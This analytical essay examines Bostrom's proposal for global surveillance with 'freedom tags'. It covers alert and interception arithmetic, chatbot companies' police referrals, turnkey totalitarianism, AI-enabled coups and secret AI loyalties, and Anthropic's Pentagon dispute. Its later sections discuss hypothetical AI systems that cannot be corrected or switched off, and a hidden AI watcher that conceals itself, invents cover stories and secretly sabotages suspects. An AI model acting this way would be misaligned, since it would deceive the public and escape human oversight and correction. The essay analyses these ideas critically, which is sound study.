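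Reviewing the alerts would be surprisingly manageable, requiring one officer for every 48,000 people. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the system might need to employ 270,000 officers. If each cost $50,000 a year, review would add only about $1.60 to the annual cost per person. An innocent person would trigger an alert about once every 2.7 years, usually without knowing it.

This estimate depends mostly on how accurate the AI is assumed to be. If the AI made a fresh judgement about each person every minute of a sixteen-hour waking day, it would make 960 judgements per person. To keep to one false alert per thousand people per day, it could be wrong only about once in a million judgements. If it were wrong once in a thousand, there would be about 8 billion false alerts a day and the stations would need 166 million officers.

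Real plotters would also be rare among the alerts. If each of the 8,300 made one attempt during the year, the officers would see about 23 genuine cases a day among 8.3 million false ones, or one in 365,000. An officer working 240 days a year would see a genuine case about once every 32 years. Psychologists have found that people who search for rare targets miss more of them, which is one reason airports insert fake images of weapons into the scans their screeners check. The monitoring stations would probably need similar tests.

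If the officers dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and sent someone to investigate the rest, 83,000 innocent people a day, or about 30 million a year, would get a visit from an inspector, a drone or the police. Most visits might be brief and polite, but a rapid-response unit is unlikely to be patient with someone it believes is about to destroy a city.

Bostrom says that whether monitoring is feasible depends on how long an attack takes to carry out, how observable the preparations are, and whether they look different from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. A ten-minute review would be quick enough for a plot that took a year, but too slow to stop someone assembling a bomb in one minute from things already on the table. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the preparations would be hard to distinguish from ordinary activity, because people handle glass, metal and batteries all day.

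### Missed attacks

The share of attackers that a system must stop varies enormously with the weapon. If the kitchen-sink hydrogen bomb example instead had 8,300 attackers, 1,245 of them would have to succeed to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A system that stopped 90 per cent of them would keep deaths below that threshold, but the remaining 830 bombs would still kill 830 million people.

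A weapon that is fatal to civilisation if even one attempt succeeds is much harder to guard against. Suppose the police stop a fraction *r* of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that they stop all *N* attempts is then *r* multiplied by itself *N* times:

Chance of stopping every attempt = *r*ᴺ

With 8,300 attempts, the results are as follows.

| Attempts intercepted | Expected number that get through | Chance of stopping all 8,300 |
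|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 | Practically nil |
| 99.9% | 8.3 | 0.02% |
| 99.99% | 0.83 | 44% |
| 99.9987% | 0.11 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99% |

If there were 8,300 attempts to destroy civilisation, a police force that stopped 99.99 per cent of them would be better than any that has ever existed, but civilisation would still be more likely than not to fall. A 90 per cent chance of survival would require stopping about 99.9987 per cent, or missing one in 79,000. If that many attempts were made every year, a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year would mean only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

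These rates leave almost no room for gaps in coverage. Even if the tags never failed, a limit of one miss in 79,000 would allow only about 105,000 people worldwide to go unmonitored, assuming plotters were no more common among them than elsewhere. In practice, plotters would try to join them. Some tags would also lose their connection, and officers could hardly ignore those failures. If one tag in a thousand failed this way on a given day, officers would have another 8.3 million alerts to handle.

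Plots that involve several people or many steps are easier to stop, because they give the system more than one chance. Suppose a plot needs five people wearing tags, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of detecting what each one is doing. If those chances are independent, it will miss all five only once in 100,000 times. That is a detection rate of 99.999 per cent, which is better than the 99.9987 per cent needed against lone attackers. The same reasoning applies to one person whose preparations take months. Bostrom thought in 2019 that a state making full use of the technology of the time could plausibly guard against a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. That seems reasonable for slow plots and for weapons that destroy one city at a time, but much less so for a pandemic that one person could start in an afternoon.

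The assumption that tags fail independently is optimistic. Five conspirators would probably all use the same trick to fool their tags, and if it worked for one, it would probably work for the rest. If they published the trick, a system that had stopped thousands of attempts could immediately start failing.

It would also be hard to find out in advance whether the system was good enough. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one plot in 79,000, testers would have to stage about 236,000 mock plots, and the system would have to detect every one. Even then, the test would cover only methods that the testers had thought of.

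### Wearable AI and monitored chats

Companies already sell AI devices that record more or less continuously. Friend, a pendant that reached customers in 2025, listens to its wearer's surroundings and sends comments to their phone. That year Amazon agreed to buy Bee, which makes a wristband that transcribes conversations, and Meta bought Limitless, which made a similar pendant. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses more closely resemble Bostrom's alternative to the necklace, since an AI assistant can process images from their camera. However, continuous use soon drains the battery.

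These products have hardware similar to a freedom tag's, though most record only sound. They differ mostly in how people use them. Customers choose to buy them and can take them off. The devices are meant to help the wearer, and no officer at a monitoring station is waiting for an alert.

AI companies' monitoring of chats is closer to the vignette, because it has the same sequence of automated alert, human review and, occasionally, police action. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems analyse what ChatGPT users write and how they behave, and trained staff examine whatever the systems flag. The staff may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.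 In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many users or conversations these came from, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a false-alarm rate or an interception rate. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027. It is also adding a very mild form of interception by letting ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

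Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does something similar. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company informed the police, who arrested her. She said she had used Claude like a diary. Anthropic made two such reports within six weeks and has published no threshold for making them, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

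None of this happens in anything close to real time. In another Florida case, a man began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, and his messages soon turned to rape and murder. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May, and the police arrested him that month. He had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) reports that after he pleaded guilty, the court put him on probation and ordered him to wear an electronic monitor for two years. His sentence is a small real example of tagging only people who are already under suspicion.

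The police may also see only half of a conversation. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but the man it put in custody may be innocent.

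The most serious known failure came before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the future attacker's account, and staff reviewed it. The company banned the account and considered alerting the Canadian police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the attacker killed eight people, six of them at a school. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not having alerted the police. The attacker had also opened a second ChatGPT account, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI said that under its revised rules it would now refer the first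 account to the police.

The software worked in this case, and the failure came when people had to decide how much suspicion was enough to act on. With a lower threshold, police would catch more future attackers but would also go to the homes of more people who were only angry, ill or writing fiction. Freedom officers would face the same choice millions of times a day.

Chat monitoring is also much narrower than the monitoring in the vignette. A company sees only what people type into its own product, and people can avoid it by using a competitor or running an openly released model on a private computer. The company can close an account, but it can't see into a kitchen or send a drone. Governments normally have to ask the company for the data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 made in emergencies.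 Anthropic requires valid legal process before it hands over such data, except where someone may be in imminent physical danger.

The reported cases also involve kinds of violence that reviewers know how to recognise, such as shootings and threats against a former partner. Someone preparing to use a new black-ball technology might ask only a few ordinary-looking questions about chemistry and never mention wanting to hurt anyone.

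## Turnkey totalitarianism

A system that could find a bomb-maker among eight billion people could also find a dissident. A government could use freedom tags against its political opponents, with the same cameras, just by changing what the software treated as suspicious and finding police willing to act on it. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that a capacity for total control has been built and held in reserve, and whoever gains access to it can use it.

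### Having the key, using it and guarding it

Having a capacity for total control is different from using it, and both are different from being able to stop others from using it. The manager of a block of flats may have a master key to every home. If he has never entered one without permission, that is good evidence about how he uses it, but poor evidence about what his successor will do or whether a thief could take the key from his desk.

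Turnkey totalitarianism describes a government that has the capacity for totalitarian control and does not use it, but cannot be sure that it will never be used. Someone else could use it, or the same government could after an election, a coup or a serious scare. Arguments about surveillance often make no progress because one side defends how present officials behave while the other worries about who will come next.

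### Warnings since 1975

In August 1975 the American senator Frank Church, whose committee was investigating the country's intelligence agencies, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the government could now monitor telephone calls, telegrams and radio messages. He thought it needed this ability to watch foreign enemies, but warned that it could turn the same equipment on Americans at any time, leaving them "no place to hide". A dictator could use it to impose "total tyranny", because he could detect even the most careful attempt to organise resistance. Church wanted law and proper supervision to prevent this. When President Ford banned political assassinations by executive order, Church objected that any later president could cancel the ban with another order.

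In a 2012 interview with *Wired*, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, William Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". Binney is a mathematician who had largely automated the worldwide eavesdropping of the US National Security Agency (NSA). As evidence, he said the agency had tapped switches inside the country, which carry most domestic traffic as well as international messages. Tapping undersea cables where they come ashore would have collected only the international messages. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that it had neither the authority nor the equipment to collect domestic traffic in the United States. EFF disputed this, citing evidence from its lawsuits about a monitoring centre in an AT&T building in San Francisco. If Binney was right, the agency had built a much wider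 capacity than its legal task required, and only rules limited its use.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden spoke of "turn-key tyranny". *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras 2013) identified him, a 29-year-old NSA contractor, as the source of a huge leak of secret documents. He complained that only policy restrained the surveillance system, so a new leader could point to some crisis and "flip the switch", and by then the public could do nothing to oppose it (*Turnkey Tyranny*). In another part of the interview, he said that he could have wiretapped anyone from his desk, including a federal judge (Truthout, *NSA Leaker Edward Snowden in His Own Words*). On his account, many people could already use the system, including contractors like him.

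Bostrom takes his own statement of the worry from Julian Sanchez, a privacy analyst then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 2013 Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule scrupulously for many years. But the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and too powerful if they ever came under the control of people acting from "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own secret judgement of the public good. Only one of those three motives requires a villain. (The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" does not appear in the passage, although Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, credits Sanchez with it.)

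In the half-century since Church's warning, the United States has kept a powerful surveillance apparatus and no dictator has seized it. This is some evidence that a country can protect such an apparatus from dictators for a long time. However, it is only one country, and its apparatus collects messages but does not put cameras around people's necks or keep officers ready to send a drone to anyone on Earth.

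### Why standby is already risky

Bostrom concedes that even a system kept on standby would have some of the drawbacks of intense social control and might make oppression more likely.

An existing surveillance system is dangerous mainly because a would-be tyrant could have it running within days. Building one would take him years, during which people could notice what he was doing and vote, sue, strike or leave. The long construction time is a reason to build early, but it also helps protect a free country that has no such system.

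A finished system also makes power more worth seizing. Someone who would not risk a coup for an ordinary presidency, which he might lose at the next election or to another coup, might risk one for an office that let him detect every later rival.

Keeping the system on standby would also mean, in practice, running part of it all the time. To work at a few hours' notice, it would need trained officers, AI already tested on real footage, and tags already in people's homes or around their necks. Proving a very low miss rate could take hundreds of thousands of mock plots, as the earlier estimate showed. Each useful thing the partial system did would give officials a reason to expand it a little.

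Small annual risks also add up when states keep a system indefinitely. If the chance of somebody capturing it is 1 per cent a year, the chance over fifty years is about 39 per cent. To keep the fifty-year risk below 5 per cent, the annual risk would have to be at most about 0.1 per cent.

Borders argues, more harshly, that politics selects for arrogance and sociopathy, so even if a wise leader holds the power for a while, somebody worse eventually gets it. He adds that states have killed far more people than private individuals have. He gives no data on what politics selects for, but he hardly needs any, since one bad successor is enough and there will be many changes of government. The record of mass killing is harder to apply, because it dates from before individuals had access to weapons that could kill billions, and a black ball would give them that access. As a remedy, he endorses reducing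 the number of people willing to use violence, which by Bostrom's reckoning would do little to lower Type-1 risk.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom suggests that good design could lower the risk of turnkey totalitarianism, for example by requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system would operate. He thinks such a system could do its official job well and still be "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

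Shared control makes theft harder, but it can also prevent timely action in an emergency. If five bodies must all agree, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing in time when the danger is real, all five will do so only 77 per cent of the time. The protection also depends on the five staying independent. If one ruler appoints all their heads, they are in effect a single body. In a note, Bostrom lists further risks. People might subvert the project while building it, or discover flaws only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

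He also argues that a well-meant project might not increase the risk of totalitarianism. If states would otherwise build something worse in a crisis, a careful project begun in calm could forestall it. The effect on the total risk depends on how likely the crisis project is. Suppose a system built hurriedly by a frightened government had a 40 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, and a careful one had a 10 per cent chance. The careful project would reduce the total risk only if, without it, the chance of a hurried one were greater than 25 per cent (10 ÷ 40).

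That calculation assumes the careful system replaces the hurried one. But a frightened government might take the careful system and remove its safeguards, quickly gaining what would otherwise have taken years to build. Panic is one of the motives Sanchez feared. The reply is much stronger if officials in a panic could not quickly undo the safeguards, so it depends heavily on the design problem that Bostrom leaves open.

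Finally, Bostrom says that even if the system did add to the risk of totalitarianism, the added risk might be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### The trade-off as an inequality

This last reply is a claim about relative sizes. Leaving aside the money, the daily intrusion and any reduction in ordinary crime, building the system in advance is worth the risk if:

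*F* × *W* × *D* > *C* × *T*

All five quantities refer to the same period, say the next century:

- *F* is the chance that a vulnerability arrives too fast for states to build the system in time.
- *W* is the chance that the system works, meaning that it prevents the devastation.
- *D* is the loss it would avert.
- *C* is the added chance that somebody captures the system and uses it for total control.
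- *T* is the loss from such a capture.

Vulnerabilities that arrive slowly do not count towards *F*, because states could wait to act until they saw them coming. *W* could be well below 100 per cent even for an excellent police force, since a single missed attempt might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Over a century | Set A: sudden danger fairly likely | Set B: sudden danger unlikely |
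|---|---|---|
| *F*, vulnerability arrives too fast | 10% | 2% |
| *W*, system works | 50% | 50% |
| *D*, loss averted | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected loss averted** | **5** | **1** |
| *C*, added chance of capture | 3% | 3% |
| *T*, loss from capture | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected loss added** | **3** | **3** |
| Verdict | Build | Do not build |

The two sets differ only in *F*, and nobody has a good way to tell whether the chance of a sudden black ball this century is 10 per cent or 2 per cent. The conclusion in Set A is also easily reversed. If life under the captured system would be twice as bad as the devastation, *T* rises to 200, the added expected loss rises to 6, and it is better not to build the system.

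Bostrom's other two replies concern *C*. Safeguards would reduce it, and it could even be negative if a careful project forestalled a worse one. If *C* were negative, building would be the better choice however unlikely a sudden black ball was. Bostrom gives no figures for any of these quantities.

### How long it might last

The size of *T* depends mostly on how long the tyranny would last. In his 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the great weakness of totalitarian regimes has been succession. Stalin and Mao kept control until they died, and then their successors relaxed the system. Richer and freer countries abroad also weakened these regimes by giving the ruling elite reason to doubt its own beliefs. A world government would have no such neighbours, and Caplan thought that new technology might let rulers screen out successors who were likely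 to reform the system.

Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His guess was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. A 25 per cent chance spread evenly over ten centuries is a little under 3 per cent a century, which happens to be close to the value of *C* in the table.

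These figures are guesses, as Caplan admitted, and the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent probably overstates the effect of unifying the world, because in some futures with only one country a tyrant has already conquered the rest. A policing system could also operate through 193 separate states, without reducing their number. But those states would all have the same equipment, and a dissident who fled abroad would have to wear another tag on arrival.

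If the regime did last a thousand years, *T* could be far larger than *D*. Devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave most people alive, and they might rebuild within a few generations. But a black ball could also kill everyone, and then *D* would be at least as large as almost anyone's estimate of *T*. People who agree about every probability in the table could therefore still disagree about whether to build the system.

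### People who can refuse

Even the worst rulers have needed many helpers. People have to read the letters, keep the files, make the arrests and sometimes fire on the crowd, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could remove much of this check, starting with the need for clerks. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, watching the world would take some 46 million officers. The earlier estimate for the freedom tag was 270,000, because software would do nearly all the watching. Sanchez gave a small example of the same effect in Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), which argues that technical arrangements limit surveillance as much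 as the law does. It quotes an employee of an American phone company that had given police a web tool for requesting customers' GPS locations. The tool handled 8 million requests in about a year, which the employee's team could never have processed by hand.

The need for many officers protects people in another way. If 1,000 officers receive an unlawful order and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or going to the press, at least one almost certainly will. A thousand copies of one AI model would not act independently, because they have the same training. If one copy obeys an order, the rest probably will too.

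*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme case. It argues that a small group could seize power if AI systems replaced the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a coup has always required. It describes several ways this might happen. The head of a state or company could deploy AI that is personally loyal to them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

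The report's argument concerns abilities that AI may acquire, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Software also can't make arrests by itself. As long as arrests depend on human police, a ruler has to persuade them, and 270,000 officers would be of little use to him if the police stayed at home. Drones and robots would weaken that check too. In a note, Bostrom considers rulers who have a centralised AI police force to suppress revolts and robots to do the work, and who could therefore kill much of their population without losing power or wrecking the economy. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to kill, since the police would keep them in office and automation would produce enough wealth for everybody. The population's safety would still depend entirely on what the ruler wanted.

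### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When AI does the work, the company that supplies it may be the one able to refuse. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

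A federal appeals court upheld this decision by two votes to one on 25 September, and the majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the full court to grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

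None of this shows that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance. The dispute was about who should set the limit. Under "any lawful use", the law sets it. Law is a stronger barrier than the internal policies that worried Snowden, but legislators can change it and officials can interpret it loosely. Under Anthropic's terms, an unelected private company would set the limit, and the Pentagon could fairly object that this gives a supplier some control over a military system.

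The case also suggests that one supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard. The KGB unit's refusal mattered in 1991 because the plotters could not find replacements in time. A government that loses one AI supplier can turn to another, unless they all refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, other companies will be less likely to refuse.

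### Who holds the key when the watcher is an AI

If an AI also made the decisions that the vignette leaves to human officers, it would be harder to tell who controlled the system. If the AI obeyed whoever was in charge of it, that person would control the system and need very few helpers. If its developers had given it a secret loyalty, the minister officially in charge might find in a crisis that he had no control over it.

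Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and audit them for secret loyalties. This would restore something like the check that reluctant soldiers provide. But somebody has to define which orders are illegitimate, and anyone who can retrain the AI can change that definition and would then control the system, whatever the constitution said.

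Suppose instead that nobody could retrain the AI or switch it off. This would prevent usurpers from capturing it, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting it. If it mistook a protest movement for a plot, it would go on arresting the protesters, and no court or parliament could stop it. The AI itself would then control the policing system, so *C* would have to include the chance that its judgement was poor or its goals were not the ones its makers intended.

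## What could be kept secret, and whether hidden policing would work

A freedom tag hangs around its wearer's neck, so a system of tags could never be secret. A hidden watcher would have to do the same work without visible equipment, published rules or officers who could say whom they worked for. Most real watchers hide some facts about themselves and publish others, but a hidden watcher would have to hide far more, and each extra secret would make some part of the policing harder.

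### Existence, powers, targets and reasons

A watcher can keep its existence, its powers, its targets or its reasons secret. Detectives who tap a phone usually hide only the target. The existence of the police and the law on phone-tapping are public, but the suspect does not know that anyone is listening to him.

Governments sometimes also hide powers. *Secret Law* (2018) argues that legal rules the public cannot read threaten democratic accountability, individual liberty and the separation of powers, but also serve practical purposes in national security. It argues that some of these rules are odious and others nearly harmless.

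The ban on nuclear physics in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story would have been public, and only the reason for it secret. (Whether secret reasons can justify a policy is a different question from whether anyone can keep them secret.)

Secrets also differ in how aware outsiders are that something is being hidden. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen gives the example of an agency withholding photographs of guards abusing detainees. The photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows the agency has them but not what they show, and a deep secret if nobody outside the agency has any idea they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private disputes, such as those over contracts. People who know that a secret exists can decide whether to look for it, but as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy?* (2010) points out, it is hard to file a freedom-of-information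 request for something you have never heard of.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only CIA officers and a few White House officials know, they probably think alike and are good at keeping quiet. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers adds few people but greatly changes the odds of keeping the secret, because assassination is illegal and the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law.

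How deep a secret is also depends on how broadly it is described. Many people already assume that governments read some private messages, so spying itself is hardly secret. The deep secret would be that an AI reads nearly everyone's messages and stops certain people from carrying out their plans.

Even a large organisation can stay officially secret for a long time. The United States set up the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, in 1961 and did not acknowledge it until 1992. But journalists had reported on it by the early 1970s, so its existence was hidden from the public for only about a decade.

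In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes two possible futures that differ mainly in what people know. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Under a "protector god", an almost all-knowing AI looks after human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their lives, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

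| | Existence | Powers | Targets | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence agency | Public | Partly secret | Secret | Public in outline |
| Freedom tag | Public | Public in outline | Public (everyone) | Public, unless stating them would spread the danger |
| Benevolent dictator | Public | Public | Public (everyone) | Public |
| Protector god | Suspected by some | Secret | Secret | Secret |
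| Hidden watcher | Deep secret | Deep secret | Deep secret | Deep secret |

The operators of the freedom tags could still keep some shallow secrets, such as exactly which hand movements set off an alert. The benevolent dictator is an open watcher with much wider powers than preventing devastation requires. Tegmark's protector god is closer to a hidden watcher, although it has a larger aim and the people in the scenario at least suspect that it exists.

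### Watching without tags

Without tags, a hidden watcher would depend on equipment that people already own or pass every day, such as phones, laptops, street cameras and payment systems. The watcher could get around encryption by breaking into a phone and reading messages before the phone encrypted them, but each break-in would leave traces that a technician might find.

Reading is also far cheaper than watching. An AI could read 10,000 words a day (roughly 13,000 tokens) for each of 8.3 billion people for about $4 billion a year, at the 2025 list price of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Continuous video and sound would cost about $9 trillion, by the earlier estimate. A very large technology company could perhaps hide $4 billion a year in its accounts, but nobody could hide $9 trillion. A hidden watcher would therefore mostly read, and would use cameras only when something it had read gave it a reason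 to.

This would leave large gaps. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025. The earlier estimate allowed for only about 105,000 unmonitored people worldwide if a weapon needs just one successful user. Most people without internet access are unlikely to run a biology laboratory, so this gap matters more for "easy nukes" than for an engineered disease.

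A plotter with internet access could leave his phone in a drawer, whereas taking off a tag under the tag system would bring the police. A hidden watcher could not forbid people to go for a walk without a phone, and so many people do this innocently that it would be a poor clue. The watcher also could not ask for a better view of what someone was holding, as a freedom officer could.

People who don't know they are being watched take fewer precautions. Between 2018 and 2021, the FBI secretly controlled Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and collected some 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices. The users wrote openly about drugs and murder because they trusted the phones. A secret global policing system would have the same advantage over anyone who used a device.

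But someone working alone doesn't have to talk to suppliers and customers, as drug traffickers do. Hidden monitoring would probably be good at finding groups like Aum Shinrikyo, whose members worked together for years. It would be much worse at finding one quiet person with a recipe and common materials, who is the hardest case for Bostrom's argument.

### A threat that nobody hears

Punishment deters people only if they know about it. A hidden watcher therefore deters nobody, beyond whatever the ordinary police already achieve.

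Secret policing cannot deter attackers who don't know about it. This matters little for the apocalyptic residual, but a great deal for extortionists and others who would attack only if they expected to get away with it. Suppose there are 8,300 undeterrable attackers and ten times as many who would be deterred if they were almost certain to be caught. An open watcher would face 8,300 attempts and a hidden one 91,300. If a single success would be fatal, a 90 per cent chance of survival would require the hidden watcher to miss no more than about one attempt in 870,000, compared with the earlier limit of one in 79,000. The ratio of ten to one is invented, but any large number of deterrable attackers would make the hidden watcher's job harder, and it would already have less information to work with.

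Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon depends entirely on the effect that a hidden watcher gives up. The cells stand in a ring around an inspector's lodge, and blinds stop the inmates from seeing whether he is looking at them. One inspector cannot watch every cell at once. He doesn't need to, because each inmate knows that he may be under observation at any moment and behaves accordingly. The prison's existence, powers and reasons are all public, and the only secret is whom the inspector is watching at that moment. If the inmates did not know that there was an inspector, he would have to watch all of them all the time and run to each cell where something went wrong. (Bentham was also a strong advocate of openness in government.)

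A hidden watcher would also lose the savings Bostrom expected from a fall in ordinary crime. Solving burglaries would soon attract attention, so it would have to ignore almost every crime it saw.

### Stopping people without explaining why

Preventing an attack is harder to hide than discovering one, because someone or something has to stop the attacker. The police ended the Anom operation in June 2021 with more than 800 arrests, and had to reveal the operation to make them. A secret policing system would have to stay hidden after each success. With 8,300 attempts a year, it would need about 23 cover stories a day.

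American drug investigators have experience with cover stories. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) describes parallel construction, in which officials conceal how they found evidence by finding it again in some other way. In one hypothetical example, a secret surveillance programme suggests that a woman in Dallas has committed an immigration offence. A local police officer follows her car until she breaks a traffic rule, then pulls her over and questions her. The authorities later tell the court that the case began with the traffic stop.

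The Drug Enforcement Administration's Special Operations Division passes tips to police forces and apparently expects them not to reveal the tips in court. Reuters journalists exposed the practice in 2013, when a senior official told them it was decades old and used daily. In an interview excerpted in R Street's *Dark side*, Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked in the division, said the aim was to give the police "just enough" to start an investigation without telling them where everything had come from.

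Human Rights Watch examined records from 95 criminal cases and conducted 24 interviews. This is good evidence that parallel construction happens, but it can't establish how often, because a case with a successful cover story looks like one that began with an ordinary traffic stop. The finding still gives some reason to think hidden policing could work, since police officers will act on a tip without knowing its source, and courts may never learn of the tip. An AI could send such tips while posing as an informant or another agency.

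A traffic stop works in a drug case because the drugs are illegal and may be in the car. In "easy nukes", the officer would find a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Legislators could ban possessing these things together if the public knew about the danger. But if the danger were secret, no law could mention it, and a prosecutor would have no case to present in court. The watcher would then have to frame the plotter for something else or stage an accident.

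Hidden police could use gentler methods against slow plots. A supplier could lose an order, a computer could corrupt a file, or an interesting job offer could arrive from another city. Each of these often happens for innocent reasons. These methods would be of little use against someone who could finish a weapon in an afternoon.

The watcher would also need to be more certain of its suspicions than an open system would. A freedom officer who is unsure can ask the wearer what he is doing, but a hidden watcher would have to either wait, perhaps too long, or sabotage someone who may be innocent. For example, if it sabotaged a chemist's harmless experiments, she could lose her career without ever learning why they failed.

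So many coincidences could eventually expose the watcher. If each intervention had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, 8,300 interventions a year would give a 56 per cent chance of exposure in the first year. At one in a million, the chance would be under 1 per cent a year but about 34 per cent over fifty years. These rates are guesses. People would also notice the pattern if a method that should work according to basic physics failed every time anyone tried it.

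To stay hidden, Tegmark's protector god lets some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares this to the work of British codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, who learned of German submarine attacks in advance. The Allies acted on only some of the warnings so that Germany would not realise they had broken its codes. They also created cover stories by sending reconnaissance planes to "discover" enemy convoys that the codebreakers had already located.

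A hidden watcher could let some attacks succeed to avoid suspicion, but only with some weapons. If each attack destroyed one city, the watcher could allow a few and still keep deaths far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, though the loss of life would be appalling. If a single attack could start a pandemic that killed billions, the watcher would have to stop every one. The record of failed attacks would therefore look most suspicious for the weapons that most need perfect interception.

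### States that refuse

A secret policing body could not ask a state to police its people, because the request would reveal that the body existed. An open authority could make that request and, if the state refused, inspect it, impose sanctions on it or threaten it with force.

A secret system would not need 193 governments to agree to a treaty, because it could break into their networks without their knowledge. This is probably secrecy's biggest practical advantage, provided that the watcher could get in everywhere. Some of the most secretive states would be among the hardest to watch, because they use isolated networks and allow few foreign devices.

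The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, is a small example of secret enforcement against an unwilling state. It damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings, so the breakdowns looked like engineering faults. In 2010 a security company in Belarus found the worm while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers. Stuxnet attacked one type of equipment at one site and stayed secret for only a few years, whereas hidden global policing would have to operate inside every country for decades.

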